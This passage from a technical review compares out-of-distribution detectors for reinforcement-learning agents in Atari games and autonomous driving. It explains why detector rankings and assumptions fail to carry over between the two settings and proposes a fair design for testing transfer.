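where d is the difference between a detector's two ranks. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Between Ant and Cartpole, the five detectors moved by 0, 3, 1, 2 and 2 places, so Σd² is 18 and ρ is 0.1. The Ant ranking therefore says almost nothing about the Cartpole ranking. This comparison is slightly unfair, because the overall scores leave out the tests that each detector wasn't designed for. PEDM and DEXTER, the detector based on time-series statistics, did face the same tests, and each beat the other on two of the four tasks.

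Rankings are no more stable within driving. SelfOracle and ThirdEye ranked in opposite orders in two Udacity studies that used the same benchmarks. Dropout uncertainty slightly outperformed SelfOracle in the later study, but on the DonkeyCar it was no better than guessing, while reconstruction error did well. However, the Udacity version measured uncertainty about the steering angle and was used to predict failures, while the DonkeyCar version measured uncertainty about safety and was used to recognise altered conditions.

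Rankings of driving policies may be more stable. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) took agents trained in CARLA, replaced the simulator's exact overhead view with one estimated from a single camera, and replaced the interface that carries out the agents' actions. The agent DriveVLM-RL completed 8 of 30 simulated drives, more than the other agents, and its advantage held on a full-size vehicle. But it had the lowest success rate of three agents in a separate CARLA test in unfamiliar towns. Even if a policy ranking carries over, a detector ranking may not, because a detector also depends on the range of normal scores in each setting.

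### Which assumptions break

The table compares typical Atari tests with typical driving tests.

| Feature | Atari | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Image content | A few flat, simple objects, often on a grey screen of 84 by 84 pixels | Textured scenes in perspective, with shadows and reflections |
| Background | Fixed for long stretches in most games | Changes with every metre the car travels |
| Actions | Up to 18 separate joystick actions | Usually continuous steering, throttle and brake |
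| Kind of shift | Noise, foreign frames, changed rules, colours or objects | Weather, strange objects, new roads, altered vehicle dynamics |
| Labels | Mostly shift labels from a known step | Shift labels in many CARLA tests, failure labels in Udacity |
| Closed loop | Yes for changed rules, no for foreign frames | Varies, and many detectors only score recordings |
| Cost of a false alarm | An interrupted game or a discarded training state | Needless braking or a sudden handover to a person |

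The difference in actions affects MDX most directly, because MDX fits a separate Gaussian for each action, using the states in which the policy chose it. A continuous steering angle provides no such groups. Dividing steering into ten ranges and the pedals into five would create 50 groups, each with its own covariance matrix to estimate. The groups for sharp turns and hard braking would have the fewest states, although these moments often matter most. Using one Gaussian for all states would avoid the problem but turn MDX into a plain Mahalanobis detector.

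Detecting unusual images by reconstruction error works best when ordinary images have similar errors, which is more plausible for an Atari game with a fixed background than for a road. In SelfOracle's sunny recordings, the curve fitted to the errors had a mean of 0.038 and a standard deviation of about 0.01. Suppose a strange object covers 1% of the image and the autoencoder reconstructs it with a squared error of 0.25 at each pixel. The object adds at most 0.0025 to the image's average error, a quarter of the normal standard deviation, so an ordinary change of scenery would easily mask the increase. In a game where the normal standard deviation was only 0.0005, the same object would raise the error by about five standard deviations.

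Prediction error has a related weakness. Much of what happens next in an Atari game follows from the screen and the agent's action. In traffic, other drivers make choices that no model can predict exactly, so a high score may come from an ordinary lane change rather than anything out of distribution.

Detectors that accumulate evidence need a change to last long enough for them to reach their threshold. Zollicoffer and colleagues define a novelty as a permanent change, so a cumulative-sum test has the rest of the episode to do this. In driving, a car may pass a strange object in a few seconds. A 50-step delay matters little if the change lasts for 700 more steps, but at 20 frames a second it is 2.5 seconds, and the object may be out of view by then.

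### How to test transfer fairly

A fair test of whether recipes and rankings carry over would run the same detectors on several Atari games and several driving setups, with about ten trained agents in each. Before the test, researchers would fix every network size, training procedure and threshold rule using a separate environment such as MiniGrid. They could then refit the detectors to normal data from each agent but not adjust anything after seeing a fault. This would prevent the kind of tuning that gave PP-Mare and RIQN a different threshold in almost every game.

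The faults used in Atari and driving should match as closely as possible. Both settings allow noise, frozen images, a stuck control, recoloured vehicles and a missing object. Freeway's black cars, for example, have an equivalent in CARLA. Researchers could match the strength of each fault by how much it lowers the reward of agents that are left out of the main test. They would need a separate group of harmless changes, since matching by reward would exclude changes that the agent handles well.

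Every altered run needs a matching unaltered run, paired by time step in Atari and by both time step and location in driving, as in the paired CARLA routes built by Gerstenecker and colleagues. Researchers should record both shift labels and failure labels, and set thresholds that produce the same number of false alarms per hour on separate normal drives.

To test whether the ranking of detectors carries over, researchers would compute the rank correlation between Atari and driving, and compare it with the correlations between two groups of Atari games and between two driving setups. If the ranking already changes from Pong to Breakout, a low correlation between Atari and CARLA wouldn't show that the switch to driving changed the ranking. The test also needs more than a few detectors. Three detectors have only six possible orders, so two unrelated rankings would match exactly one time in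 six.

Testing transfer from a simulator to a car requires a different experiment, because Gerstenecker and colleagues don't argue that results from their routes apply directly to real roads. A small physical car and a simulated copy of its track would be enough. Researchers would fit each detector in the simulator and test three versions on the real car: one unchanged, one with a new threshold set from a few normal real laps, and one refitted entirely on real laps.

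Suppose a detector scores normal simulated laps between 1 and 3, normal real laps between 5 and 7, and faulty real laps between 8 and 10. With a threshold of 3.5 from the simulator, it would raise an alarm on every real lap. Its AUROC on real laps would still be 1.0, because every faulty lap scores higher than every normal one. Raising the threshold to 7.5 would fix the false alarms. If the scores of normal and faulty real laps overlapped completely, no threshold would help and the detector would need refitting. Reporting both the false positive rate and the AUROC on real laps would show whether a detector needs a new threshold or refitting.
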